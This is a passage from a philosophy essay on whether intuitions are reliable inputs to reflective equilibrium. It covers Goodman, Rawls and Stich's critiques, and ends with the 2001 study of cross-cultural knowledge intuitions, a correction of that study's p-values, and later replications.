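# Are Intuitions Reliable Enough for Reflective Equilibrium? Stich, Cummins and Experimental Philosophy

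## How reflective equilibrium uses intuitions

Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which general principles to accept. A person compares a principle with their own judgements about particular cases and revises one or the other where they conflict, until everything fits. The name also refers to the state in which this process ends. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of logic. John Rawls named it in 1971 and used it to argue for a theory of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and some philosophers hold that their colleagues use it in every other branch of philosophy too.

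Many of the judgements used in reflective equilibrium are intuitions. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) define an intuition about knowledge as a spontaneous judgement about a specific case, which the person may be unable to support with a plausible justification. For example, someone hears a short story about a character who believes something and immediately judges whether the character knows it. Testing a theory against such judgements is called the method of cases. If the judgements are unreliable, a principle fitted to them may be unreliable too, so critics of reflective equilibrium have concentrated on its use of intuitions.

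### Goodman on rules of inference

Goodman set out the procedure in his lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, published in 1955. He began by asking what justifies a deduction. The usual answer is that it follows the rules of logic. An argument that follows them is valid even if its conclusion is false, so we can justify the deduction without knowing the facts it concerns. But the rules also need a justification. Some philosophers had tried to derive them from self-evident axioms, and others from the nature of the human mind. Goodman thought that the particular inferences people actually make and accept justify the rules.

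That makes a circle, since inferences get their justification from rules and rules get theirs from inferences. Goodman called the circle a virtuous one and gave two instructions for going round it:

- If a rule yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, we amend the rule.
- If an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend, we reject the inference.

When no more adjustments are necessary the work is finished, and "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either."

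The same lecture contains an example of the first instruction. Suppose we want rules for when one statement confirms another. It seems plausible that a statement confirms any hypothesis that entails it. It seems just as plausible that whatever confirms a statement also confirms its consequences. Now take any two unrelated statements, A and B. The conjunction "A and B" entails A, so by the first rule A confirms the conjunction. The conjunction also entails B, so by the second rule A confirms B. Every statement would then confirm every other, and a fact about prime numbers would support a claim about the far side of the moon. Nobody will accept that inference, so we must give up at least one of the rules. Goodman noted that the logician Carl Hempel gave up the first while Rudolf Carnap gave up both, so people can agree that a result is intolerable without agreeing on how to repair the rules.

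Goodman thought we make this same adjustment when we define a word already in use. A definition of "tree" has to include what people call trees and exclude what they refuse to call trees. Once it passes that test, it can settle cases that usage leaves open. Sometimes we instead change our usage to fit the definition, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. Applying the method to definitions extends it from logic to questions such as what knowledge is.

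### Rawls and considered judgements

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, applied the method to the principles that should govern a society's main institutions, and credited Goodman in a footnote. Rawls imagined people choosing those principles without knowing facts about themselves that might bias the choice, such as whether they are rich or poor. To find the right description of the choice, he proposed to "work from both ends". One starts from conditions on the choice that seem reasonable, works out which principles they lead to, and compares these with the judgements about justice one already holds. Some of those judgements are very firm, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Others, such as judgements about the correct distribution of wealth, are less certain, and for these one looks to the principles for guidance. When the principles and judgements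 conflict, one can change the conditions or withdraw the judgement, even a firm one, since firm judgements are fixed only provisionally.

Goodman put almost no restriction on which inferences count. Rawls admitted only "considered judgements", those a person makes in conditions that favour judging well. The person must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. Rawls set aside judgements that someone makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain from the answer.

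This filter tests the circumstances of a judgement but not its content, so a calm, confident and disinterested person can still bring a terrible judgement to the process. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who judges, under ideal conditions, that morality requires occasional random killing. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Cath (2016) replied that if this person's other beliefs resemble ours, the judgement will clash with nearly all of them and the person will soon give it up. If the person's outlook is strange throughout, the judgement may well survive, but Cath doubted that holding it would then be obviously unreasonable for that person. This reply is only partly reassuring, because it grants that where the process ends can depend on where it starts.

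Considered judgements overlap with intuitions, but a considered judgement can be a general principle, and a person may have reached it by reasoning. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, argue against defining the method's input as intuitions, because that would exclude beliefs from perception, memory or earlier theorising, and would include intuitions that a person feels the pull of but thinks mistaken. Evidence against intuitions is therefore not necessarily evidence against every use of reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun do allow that some fields may need intuitions. The theory of knowledge seems to be one, since, as Weinberg and colleagues point out, nearly all of the large literature on defining knowledge since the 1960s tests definitions against intuitions about cases.

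### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium, which he later named narrow and wide, that differ in how far they can move someone from their initial judgements. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that already fit their judgements fairly well and smooths out the exceptions, which produces a tidy description of what they already thought. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and the outcome has to agree with their background theories, for instance in psychology or the theory of meaning. Rawls wanted the wide version for moral philosophy, but he admitted that nobody could complete it because nobody can examine every possible view. In practice, people compare the few serious candidates.

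Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version after Rawls, added that background theories must draw on something other than the judgements they are meant to support. Otherwise the same judgements would count twice.

Defenders often answer doubts about intuitions by pointing to wide equilibrium. If psychologists find that people's verdicts shift with the order in which they hear the cases, a person can take that finding into account and discount the verdicts it affects. This is an advantage over the narrow version, but the method still depends on judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a theory changes the outcome only if the person reflecting finds it convincing.

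### What does equilibrium have to do with justification?

Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, distinguished two readings of Goodman's proposal. On the constitutive reading, to be justified is to be in reflective equilibrium, much as to be a triangle is to be a closed plane figure with three sides. On the evidential reading, reaching equilibrium is good evidence that a set of rules is justified, but being justified is something else. Stich thought the constitutive reading was closer to Goodman's intentions and argued only against that one.

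Which criticisms apply depends on the reading, because an identity is much easier to refute than a claim about evidence. If someone could bring an absurd rule of inference into equilibrium with their own practice, and the rule would still be unjustified, then equilibrium and justification are different things. One such case, even an imaginary one, refutes the identity. It doesn't refute the evidential reading, because equilibrium can be good evidence of justification without guaranteeing it, as smoke is good evidence of fire even though some smoke has other causes. To refute the evidential reading, a critic has to show that equilibrium is often misleading, or that nobody has good reason to regard it as a guide. This takes information about how people actually judge and whether anyone can check their judgements.

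Disagreement also raises a different problem on each reading. Suppose two people reach equilibrium on incompatible principles. On the constitutive reading, each principle is justified for the person who holds it, and a defender must either accept that relativism or explain why one person's equilibrium counts for more. (Goodman allowed that there may be alternative sets of equally valid rules.) A defender of the evidential reading can hold that the evidence has misled at least one of the two, but we would still want to know which.

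### A worked example: Bob and the Buick

Take the principle that knowledge is justified true belief. In full, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

(i) P is true,
(ii) S believes P, and
(iii) S is justified in believing P.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) found versions of this definition in Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and possibly in Plato, and described two cases against it. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but Gettier took it to be clear that Smith does not know it. Cases in which someone has a justified true belief that most philosophers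 refuse to call knowledge are now called Gettier cases.

Weinberg and colleagues wrote a simpler case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks Jill drives an American car. He is unaware that a thief recently stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The reader decides whether Bob knows that Jill's car is American or merely believes it.

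The definition gives a definite answer. Bob's belief is true, because a Pontiac is an American car. He holds it sincerely, and years of acquaintance with Jill's Buick justify it. So Bob knows. The standard verdict among philosophers is that he only believes it, since it is a matter of luck that the replacement was American too. Someone who shares that verdict is now facing three statements that cannot all be true:

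1. Justified true belief is enough for knowledge.
2. Bob has a justified true belief that Jill drives an American car.
3. Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car.

The definition conflicts with the content of the intuition but, as Cath explains, is consistent with the psychological fact that people have the intuition. The conflict arises when a person treats the intuition as correct and so accepts statement 3. They could then deny statement 2, but if long experience of what a friend drives cannot justify Bob's belief, very few everyday beliefs are justified. The remaining option is to reject statement 1, so by Goodman's first instruction the principle has to change.

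One natural amendment is to add condition (iv), that S's belief does not rest on a false belief. Bob presumably believes, falsely, that Jill still drives the Buick, and his belief that she drives an American car rests on this, so under the new definition he does not know that she does. Smith does not have knowledge either, because he reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job.

It may not last, though. Nothing in the story shows that Bob has the intermediate belief about the Buick. If he infers directly from "Jill has driven a Buick for years" that "Jill drives an American car", he relies on nothing false, and he counts as knowing after all under the new definition. Or suppose Jill's mechanic has also told Bob, truthfully, that she refuses to drive anything but American cars. Bob now has one bad ground and one good one. Many people would say that he knows, but condition (iv),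 read strictly, implies that he doesn't. The wording needs more work, and we have to test each new version against more cases.

For someone who reads the same story and judges that Bob does know, statement 3 is false and there is no conflict. The definition already implies their verdict, and they have a reason to reject the fourth condition, which implies the opposite when applied as intended. If they judge Smith's case and others like it in the same way, they can keep justified true belief as their definition of knowledge in narrow reflective equilibrium. Both people started with the same principle and the same story, followed Goodman's instructions equally faithfully, and differed only in their verdict about Bob.

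The verdict "he does not know" forces a change in the definition only for someone who won't give up the verdict. A person could find it intuitive and still reject it because the old definition is simple and fits nearly everything else, just as we gave up the habit of calling whales fish. Rawls thought people especially likely to revise a judgement when they find an explanation of it that undermines their confidence. Beyond that, philosophers who favour the method have offered little guidance about whether to revise the judgement or the principle. According to Cath, many of them suggest that it depends on how strong the initial belief is and how powerful the principle is.

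The example raises three questions. The first is whether other people's verdicts could lead them, without making a mistake, to different principles from ours. Rawls saw this possibility but put it aside, assuming that people's principles would be roughly the same or divide along a few familiar lines. The second is whether verdicts do differ. When Weinberg and colleagues gave the Buick story to students at Rutgers University, a large majority of the Western students answered that Bob only believes, while a majority of the East Asian students answered that he really knows. The third is whether anyone can check which verdicts are right when they conflict, as a scientist checks an instrument before relying on its readings.

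## Stich's argument that different people can reach different equilibria

Two people can follow Goodman's instructions faithfully and end up with different principles because their verdicts differ, as in the Buick example. Stich points out in the encyclopedia entry *Epistemic relativism* that this can also happen because they are willing to amend different rules.

Stich developed two independent objections. The first is that someone could reach equilibrium on an obviously bad rule, which would show that being justified is not the same as being in equilibrium. The second applies even if philosophers find a perfect definition of justification. People elsewhere might reason differently and judge reasoning by a different standard, so Stich asks why we should care whether our reasoning meets our own.

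### Can a bad rule pass the test?

The main example in Stich and Nisbett's *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) is the gambler's fallacy. Someone throwing two dice and hoping for a seven may think that a seven becomes more likely with every throw that fails to produce one. This reasoning follows the rule that, in a fair game of chance, an outcome is more likely after n + 1 failures in a row than after n. The rule is false because earlier throws have no effect on later ones. Someone about to make twenty throws has a 97% chance of at least one seven, but if the first nineteen fail, the chance on the twentieth is still one in six.

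Stich and Nisbett argued that this rule would pass Goodman's test for many gamblers. It matches the bets they make, and they would probably agree with it if someone stated it to them. Even the author of a logic textbook agreed with it. Henry Coppée, who was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his *Elements of Logic* first appeared, wrote in the revised edition (1874) that if a face of a die fails to appear in very many throws, its chances grow "until they approach very near to certainty".

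The evidence about gamblers was mostly anecdotal, as Stich and Nisbett admitted, but they had experiments on a different mistake. Psychologists showed people figures like these for a medical treatment:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

The recovery rate is 87.5% with or without the treatment, so the figures are not evidence that it works. Many participants concluded that it did, often citing the 581 people who recovered after treatment. They were also willing to endorse the general rule behind their answer, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely. This is not quite evidence of equilibrium, because someone may endorse a rule in an experiment and drop it after more thought. Stich and Nisbett acknowledged that their evidence was weaker on this point.

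A defender of Goodman can say that people would drop such rules if someone taught them better. Stich and Nisbett had often persuaded believers in the gambler's fallacy to give it up by asking how a number could become more likely if earlier throws had no influence on later ones. But they had also made a few people doubt the correct view, by arguing that a fair coin must produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so a run of heads has to bring extra tails. (In fact, after ten heads in a row, another 990 tosses will produce about 495 heads, for a total of 505 in 1,000, so the proportion approaches half without extra tails.) They stopped before converting anyone, for moral reasons. If a persuasive teacher can move the same student in either direction, reflection may have no single outcome even for one person.

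The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought the experiments showed much less. Someone may have sound rules of inference but apply them badly through inattention or limited memory, just as people who know a language well still garble sentences when they are tired. They may also misunderstand the question or add an assumption. Stich and Nisbett themselves noted that the longer we wait for a working lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds, so a gambler may be applying a good rule where it doesn't hold. More recently, Dorst has argued in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that real people who commit the fallacy might not be irrational.

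*Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (Stich 1991), a reply to four critics, accepted that any one experiment might be explained in Cohen's way. But Cohen had also held that a fallacious rule could never pass the test, because in principle we can teach anyone the correct rules. Stich found this incredible, given that some people have severe mental illness or dementia. Coppée seems to me a harder case for Cohen, because explaining a rule in a textbook is unlikely to be a lapse of attention.

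### Why a merely possible case is enough

The dispute with Cohen matters less than it seems to, because Stich treated the constitutive reading as an analysis of our ordinary concept of justification. One imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such an analysis, so Stich needs only two premises:

1. Someone could be in reflective equilibrium on the gambler's fallacy.
2. That person would not be justified in using it.

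Premise 1 is hard to deny, since nobody can show by pure thought that strange rules will always fail the test. Premise 2 rests on an intuition about a case. Stich and Nisbett defended the premise by remarking that nearly all philosophers share this intuition. This is the method of cases, which Stich later came to distrust. The argument still works against anyone who trusts that method, because their own way of testing definitions gives them a reason to reject this definition.

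A defender could deny premise 2 and insist that the rule is justified for the gambler, though not for us. In 1988 Stich knew of nobody bold enough to publish this view. But according to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, a similar answer has become standard among coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together. They accept that people with incompatible systems of belief can all be justified. The disagreement is over whether justification requires only careful reflection by one's own standards, or also requires correct standards of reasoning. Michael DePaul, whose work the handout discusses, thinks it requires correct standards, and gives avoiding the gambler's fallacy as an example.

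Moving to wide reflective equilibrium makes real counterexamples harder to find, because nobody knows what a gambler would believe after working out a complete philosophy. But they are still possible, since a gambler who sincerely believes that fate evens out everyone's luck has a background theory that supports the gambler's fallacy. Stich suspected that the wide version might even encourage bad rules, because many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views.

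Stich and Nisbett had tried a different repair, on which a rule is justified if it is in equilibrium for the experts on that kind of inference. This excludes the gambler, but it also implies that anyone who says "the experts reject this rule, but it is justified" contradicts themselves, when they may only be foolish. Stich and Nisbett therefore let the speaker choose the experts, so that calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that a group might choose a charismatic guru with insane rules, and that this wouldn't make it rational for the group to follow them. By 1988 Stich had given up the proposal. Any community of experts could go wrong, and defining experts as people whose reasoning is justified would be circular.

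### Why should our standards count?

Stich's other objection applies even to a definition of justification that avoids all these counterexamples. He was objecting to what he called analytic epistemology, meaning any attempt to settle which ways of reasoning are right by analysing ordinary concepts such as "justified" and "rational". An analytic epistemologist works out what our concept of justification requires, then checks whether our reasoning meets that requirement. Candidates for the requirement include reflective equilibrium and reliability, the tendency to produce true beliefs.

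A culture could reason very differently from ours, have different concepts for judging reasoning, and meet its own standards as well as we meet ours. Knowing that a way of reasoning meets its own culture's standards would not help anyone choose between the two, because both do. We would first need a reason to prefer one set of standards, and analysing our own concepts doesn't give us one.

Stich gave a possible real example from West Africa. Hallen and Sodipo studied Yoruba words for assessing beliefs and concluded that Yoruba speakers do not distinguish knowledge from mere true belief as English speakers do. The Yoruba word *mo* covers beliefs for which a person has immediate, eyewitness evidence, and *gbagbo* covers the rest. Dictionaries translate the two words as "knowledge" and "belief", but most scientific knowledge would not count as *mo*, because people get it by inference or from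 other people's reports. Stich thought such evidence was hard to interpret and made his conclusion about the Yoruba conditional on Hallen and Sodipo being right.

Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, would answer that justification has to stop somewhere, and that anyone who asks why they should hold justified beliefs hasn't understood the word "justified". P. F. Strawson had similarly defended inductive reasoning by arguing that relying on it is part of what we mean by being reasonable. Wesley Salmon replied that in that case it is unclear why anyone should want to be reasonable. Stich generalised Salmon's reply. He agreed that justification stops somewhere, but argued that people also value happiness, accurate prediction and true belief, and that we can use those values to judge our standards of reasoning.

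The essential point of Stich's argument is that our concepts are idiosyncratic, and the imagined culture only makes this vivid. Readers often take it for an argument from cultural diversity. Alvin Goldman, a leading defender of reliability as the test of justification, read it that way, and Stich told him it was a mistake. Goldman's own analysis illustrates the point. He counted a belief as justified if the process behind it would produce a high enough proportion of truths in "normal worlds", worlds where our general beliefs about reality are true. We could raise the required proportion, or ask about the actual world instead, and get a slightly different concept. We can ask why ours is better even if nobody uses the alternative. Stich's argument would therefore stand even if the later surveys by Weinberg and colleagues had found no differences between groups.

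Goldman suggested that if other languages contain other standards, we could add them to our own. Stich replied that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about the result. He could, for instance, learn to rank beliefs by how well they agree with a sacred text without valuing a high ranking.

However, a concept can have many close alternatives and still pick out something worth having. A water authority could have set its limit for lead slightly higher or lower, and water that meets the limit would still be better to drink than water that doesn't. Perhaps justified beliefs are valuable for a reason that applies equally to beliefs that meet a nearby standard. Stich's argument does show that we need such a reason, and that the meaning of the word "justified" doesn't provide it.

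### The genie and Stich's pragmatism

*The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich 1991) summarises two chapters of Stich's 1990 book of the same name. To find out what people value in reasoning, Stich imagined a powerful genie who offers to change how we form beliefs. The genie could give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, or it could give us more beliefs that are JUSTIFIED*, where the asterisk marks one of the neighbouring concepts. Stich would not know which to choose. He saw no intrinsic value in meeting the standard our culture happened to pass down, and no reason to think that justified beliefs would serve our other goals better than JUSTIFIED* ones.

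An obvious answer is that we want justified beliefs because they are more likely to be true. The 1988 paper left room for this, though Stich noted that we would then value the beliefs for their likely truth, whatever our word "justified" happened to mean. In the book, he tried to rule out that answer by treating truth as another idiosyncratic concept. Whether a belief is true depends on how we match it to the world. We ordinarily count the belief that Thales drank water as true if he drank H₂O. But we could define TRUE* so that the belief also counts as TRUE* if he drank XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. Stich saw nothing special about the ordinary way of matching beliefs to the world, and thought that most people would stop caring about truth for its own sake once they understood this.

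Few philosophers followed him there. In a review of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Solomon (1994) objected that having several acceptable concepts of truth would give us no reason to stop caring about truth, especially if those concepts agree about most beliefs. In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) defended truth as a means to other things. Stich had given the example of Harry, who misses a flight because he has the wrong departure time and so avoids a fatal crash. Loewer compared this case to a card bet. A bet that pays $1,000 unless an ace comes up is better than one that pays only on an ace, even if an ace then comes up. Loewer used decision theory to generalize the point. If someone chooses the action with the highest expected value, free information relevant to the choice never lowers that value, and more accurate information usually raises it. Harry's luck therefore gives us no reason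 to stop trying to learn departure times.

Stich's own proposal was to judge ways of thinking by how well they bring about whatever people intrinsically value. This view is pragmatic, and it is also relativist because the best way of thinking can vary with a person's goals and circumstances. Some ways of thinking will still work much better than others for a particular person in a particular situation. Solomon pointed out that happiness may be no easier to reach in practice than truth, because psychologists have found that people also make mistakes in predicting what will benefit them.

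Gilbert Harman thought that the argument against caring about truth would equally undermine caring whether our desires are satisfied, which would be fatal for pragmatism. Stich replied by returning to the genie, who offers to change our minds and leave the world alone. To satisfy more of our desires, the genie would have to make us want what we already have, and most people wouldn't find that tempting. But Harman left the details of the objection to the reader, and Stich's reply doesn't answer one version of it. A desire for water, like a belief about water, has to be matched to something in the world. If the matching that makes beliefs true isn't special, the matching that makes desires satisfied doesn't seem special either. This is a problem for Stich because his pragmatism requires that satisfying our desires matters.

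### Does the argument carry over to moral principles?

Stich's examples are rules of inference, but reflective equilibrium has its greatest influence in ethics. The person who sincerely judges that morality requires occasional random killing is a moral counterpart of the gambler. If such a person could reach equilibrium, and we would still refuse to call their principle justified, the constitutive reading fails in ethics too. But we can show the gambler's mistake with arithmetic and a long record of dice throws, whereas our confidence that random killing is wrong comes from moral judgements, which are the method's starting point. This makes it easier in ethics to insist that each person's principles are justified for them, although anyone who believes in moral facts independent of our opinions will find this no more plausible than the claim that the gambler is justified.

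It is also easier to believe that moral equilibria differ. Cohen accepted that there may be several coherent equilibria in ethics and politics but denied this for reasoning, because people can value different possible worlds but there is only one actual world to know. Stich suspected that Cohen had a point and had no worked-out answer. One possible reply comes from Stich's encyclopedia entry, which argues that a single world can reward different methods. If a demon began feeding everyone misleading evidence, a person who had always reasoned madly might start to do better than the rest of us. In ethics, Stich later defended a stronger claim than Cohen's. Winther (2013), reviewing Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, reports that Stich argued that rational moral disagreement could persist even under ideal conditions.

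T. M. Scanlon denied that accepting reflective equilibrium as a method commits anyone to relativism. If he met someone who had reached a different moral equilibrium, he would ask where they had diverged. If they had started from different considered judgements, he would reconsider whose were correct. If they had diverged later, he would ask whether the other person's revisions were reasonable and whether to change his own. He would call the other person's principles justified only if he judged that person's starting points and every later step sound.

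This is sensible advice, and it may expose a mistake on either side. The seminar handout considers the case where both people examine each other's reasoning and still disagree. Each will then use their own moral views to judge the other's starting points unsound. Scanlon can accept that, since we have to judge from some set of views, but doing so abandons the simple constitutive reading, because an equilibrium now has to be sound as well as stable. A person who asks why Scanlon's judgement of soundness should count has returned to Stich's question about standards.

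Stich's pragmatic answer is harder to apply to moral principles than to rules of inference. With rules of inference, we can ask whether a way of thinking leads to happiness or accurate prediction. But two people with different moral principles may disagree about whose happiness matters, or whether happiness matters more than honesty, so judging their principles by what they value would repeat the disagreement. Stich conceded that when people value different things for their own sake, there is little room for debate.

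DePaul responded by defending the method while conceding that someone with strange enough starting beliefs could accept almost anything in reflective equilibrium. He argued that any other method would tell us to stop reflecting, leave out relevant beliefs without grounds, or ignore the conclusions we reach, and that each of these is irrational. If he is right, two people can both rationally follow the method to incompatible moral principles, even though at least one of them started from judgements that lead away from the truth.

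## Do intuitions differ between groups? The 2001 study and its replications

Stich's argument needed only an imaginary group of people who reason and judge differently from us. Some critics replied that such people might be psychologically impossible, in which case philosophers could ignore them. Weinberg and colleagues tried to show that such people exist.

### The black box argument

Their target was any method that takes intuitions about knowledge as input and produces norms as output, such as rules for forming beliefs or claims about which beliefs count as knowledge. The only other requirement was that significantly different intuitions would lead to significantly different norms. Reflective equilibrium was their first example. They called such a method a "black box", because their argument doesn't depend on what happens inside it:

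1. If two groups have significantly different intuitions, the same black box will give them different norms.
2. The method gives us no reason to prefer the norms that come from our intuitions.
3. Some real groups do have significantly different intuitions.

If all three are true, we can't use the method to work out how we ought to reason. A relativist could answer that each group should follow its own norms. Weinberg and colleagues thought this preposterous, since it would mean that the right way to form beliefs differs between rich and poor people, or between white people and people of colour.

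They called their results preliminary and did not claim to have proved the third premise. They wanted only to shift the burden of proof. Philosophers who wrote about "our" intuitions had assumed that other people shared them, and that assumption needs evidence like any other psychological claim.

### What the experiments found

Most of the participants were students in large classes at Rutgers. They read short stories and chose whether the character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators had reported that East Asians pay more attention to context and similarity, and Westerners to individual objects and causes. The Buick case closely resembles ordinary knowledge, except that the evidence behind Bob's belief is out of date. Weinberg and colleagues therefore expected East Asian students to be more willing than Western students to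 say that Bob knows, and the results fitted this prediction.

They also expected Westerners to be more willing to say that someone has knowledge when it comes from a source nobody else shares. In the Truetemp case, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he doesn't know this has happened. He comes to believe that his room is at 71 degrees, and it is. About 32% of Western students said he knows that it is 71 degrees, compared with 12% of East Asian students.

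The difference was no longer significant when the story involved a community. When scientists sent by the elders did the rewiring, 77 of 217 Western students and 5 of 20 East Asian students answered "really knows". When a meteor gave everyone on an island the same ability, 2 of 10 Western students and 10 of 31 East Asian students gave that answer. Weinberg and colleagues had predicted this too, but with only 20 East Asian students in the first comparison and 10 Western students in the second, they could easily have missed a real difference.

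They had made no prediction about students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, and analysed their answers only after seeing the East Asian result. These students differed from Western students in the Buick case and in two others, the cancer and zebra cases, where Western and East Asian students had not differed. In the cancer case, Jim believes on good evidence that using nicotine without smoking doesn't cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't. In the zebra case, a man at the zoo correctly identifies a zebra, though he couldn't have told it apart from a mule cleverly disguised as one.

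The researchers also gave versions of the same two cases to adults they approached near shops in New Brunswick, New Jersey. People who had never attended college were more likely to answer "really knows" than people who had.

| Case | Groups | "Really knows" | Published value | Correct two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick | Western / East Asian | 17 of 66 / 13 of 23 | 0.0064 | 0.010 |
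| Buick | Western / South Asian | 17 of 66 / 14 of 23 | 0.0024 | 0.0045 |
| Truetemp (Charles) | Western / East Asian | 61 of 189 / 3 of 25 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Cancer | Western / South Asian | 7 of 66 / 7 of 23 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Zebra | Western / South Asian | 19 of 62 / 12 of 24 | 0.0499 | 0.13 |
| Cancer | College / no college | 6 of 35 / 12 of 24 | 0.0068 | 0.010 |
| Zebra | College / no college | 4 of 34 / 8 of 24 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

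### An error in the statistics

The last two columns differ because Weinberg and colleagues published the wrong quantity. They used Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising a result would be if group membership made no difference. In the Buick case, 30 of the 89 Western and East Asian students said that Bob knows. If ethnicity were irrelevant, these 30 would be a random selection from the 89. The probability that exactly 13 of them would be East Asian is

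P(13) = C(23, 13) × C(66, 17) / C(89, 30) ≈ 0.0064,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This is the published value. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so we also have to include the chance of 14 or more, which brings the total to 0.0083. A two-sided test adds the results in the other direction that are at least as improbable, here two or fewer East Asian students, with a probability of 0.0022. The p-value is therefore about 0.010.

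The error is easiest to see in a story Weinberg and colleagues used as a check. Dave gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and is right about half the time. Only 2 of 61 Western students and none of 8 East Asian students said that he knew. If two students are drawn at random from the 69, the most likely outcome is that both are Western, with probability C(61, 2) / C(69, 2) = 1,830 / 2,346 ≈ 0.78. They reported this number as the p-value. But every possible outcome is at least as extreme as the most likely one, so the correct p-value is 1.

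All eleven values in their appendix have the same error. With the correct values, five of the seven reported differences are still significant at the usual 5% level, but neither zebra result is. Seyedsayamdost, who later repeated the experiments, reprinted the published values and described the tests as two-sided.

A second problem is the number of tests. Weinberg and colleagues reported at least thirteen comparisons, counting two null results for which they gave no figures. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0038, and none of the seven differences meets that threshold. This correction is harsh for the East Asian results, which the researchers had predicted, but more reasonable for the South Asian results, which they had not.

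### Repeating the Buick experiment

Kim and Yuan's *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015) is the closest replication. They used the original wording and surveyed students in person at Yale, another university in the northeastern United States. Of 82 East Asian students, 85% answered that Bob only believes, compared with 86% of 58 white students. The East Asian students gave almost the same answers whether or not English was their first language.

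Seyedsayamdost tested students at the London School of Economics and ran several surveys online. Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, put the Buick case at the end of a longer survey of 208 Canadian undergraduates. Their participants could also answer that the story was unclear. Anyone who said that Bob knows then had to choose whether he does know or only feels as if he knows. The table counts those who still said he knows.

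| Study of the Buick case | Western | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | 17 of 66 (26%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Nagel and colleagues | 20 of 63 (32%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Seyedsayamdost, London students | 12 of 79 (15%) | 11 of 41 (27%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Seyedsayamdost, online survey | 17 of 75 (23%) | 8 of 36 (22%) | too few to test |
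| Seyedsayamdost, Harvard website | 33 of 193 (17%) | too few to test | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Kim and Yuan | 8 of 58 (14%) | 12 of 82 (15%) | not reported |

Across the three replication samples that compared East Asian and Western participants using the original answer options, 31 of 159 East Asian participants (19%) and 37 of 212 Western participants (17%) said that Bob knows. The majority of East Asian participants who said this in the 2001 study consisted of 13 people, and was very probably due to chance in a small sample.

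The evidence about South Asian participants is less clear. Seyedsayamdost found no difference in London but a significant one on the Harvard website, where the version used Japanese cars and only 15 participants were South Asian. In Nagel and colleagues' data, the South Asian rate is 11 percentage points above the white rate, but that gap could easily be chance in groups of that size.

In an earlier discussion of this gap, Nagel had suggested, without evidence, that the South Asian students might have been less engaged with the story. Stich (2011), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, objected that one can imagine such a flaw in any survey, and that Nagel looked for flaws only in results that went against her view. This is a fair criticism of Nagel's reasoning, but it doesn't make the 2001 result stronger.

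The other cases have had fewer tests. In Seyedsayamdost's two Truetemp samples, 15 of 67 East Asian and 29 of 104 Western participants said that Charles knows. These samples were too small to rule out a modest difference. To test for differences by education, Seyedsayamdost surveyed 241 people and found none that were significant in the cancer or zebra cases. The Buick case produced a significant difference in the first survey, where 45% of people who had never attended college said "really knows", compared with 21% of those who had. In the second survey the order was reversed, with 24% of those who had never attended college and 36% of those who had giving that answer.

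### Other countries and other languages

Nearly all of these participants lived in Western countries, and all answered in English. Nagel and colleagues warned that some of their minority students were probably second- or third-generation immigrants, who might think much like the majority. Sękowski's *Analiza empirycznych argumentów na rzecz tezy o zróżnicowaniu kulturowym intuicji epistemicznych* (2019) reviews the 2001 study and these three replications, and argues that it is hasty to conclude from such studies that intuitions about knowledge are universal.

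For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one of their two Gettier cases, Luke believes that someone in his office has been to Las Vegas, because his colleague Victor has convincingly faked a holiday there. Luke is right, but only because another colleague went in secret. The study asked whether people distinguish knowledge from justified true belief, so the main analysis covered the 245 participants who thought the characters' beliefs were justified.

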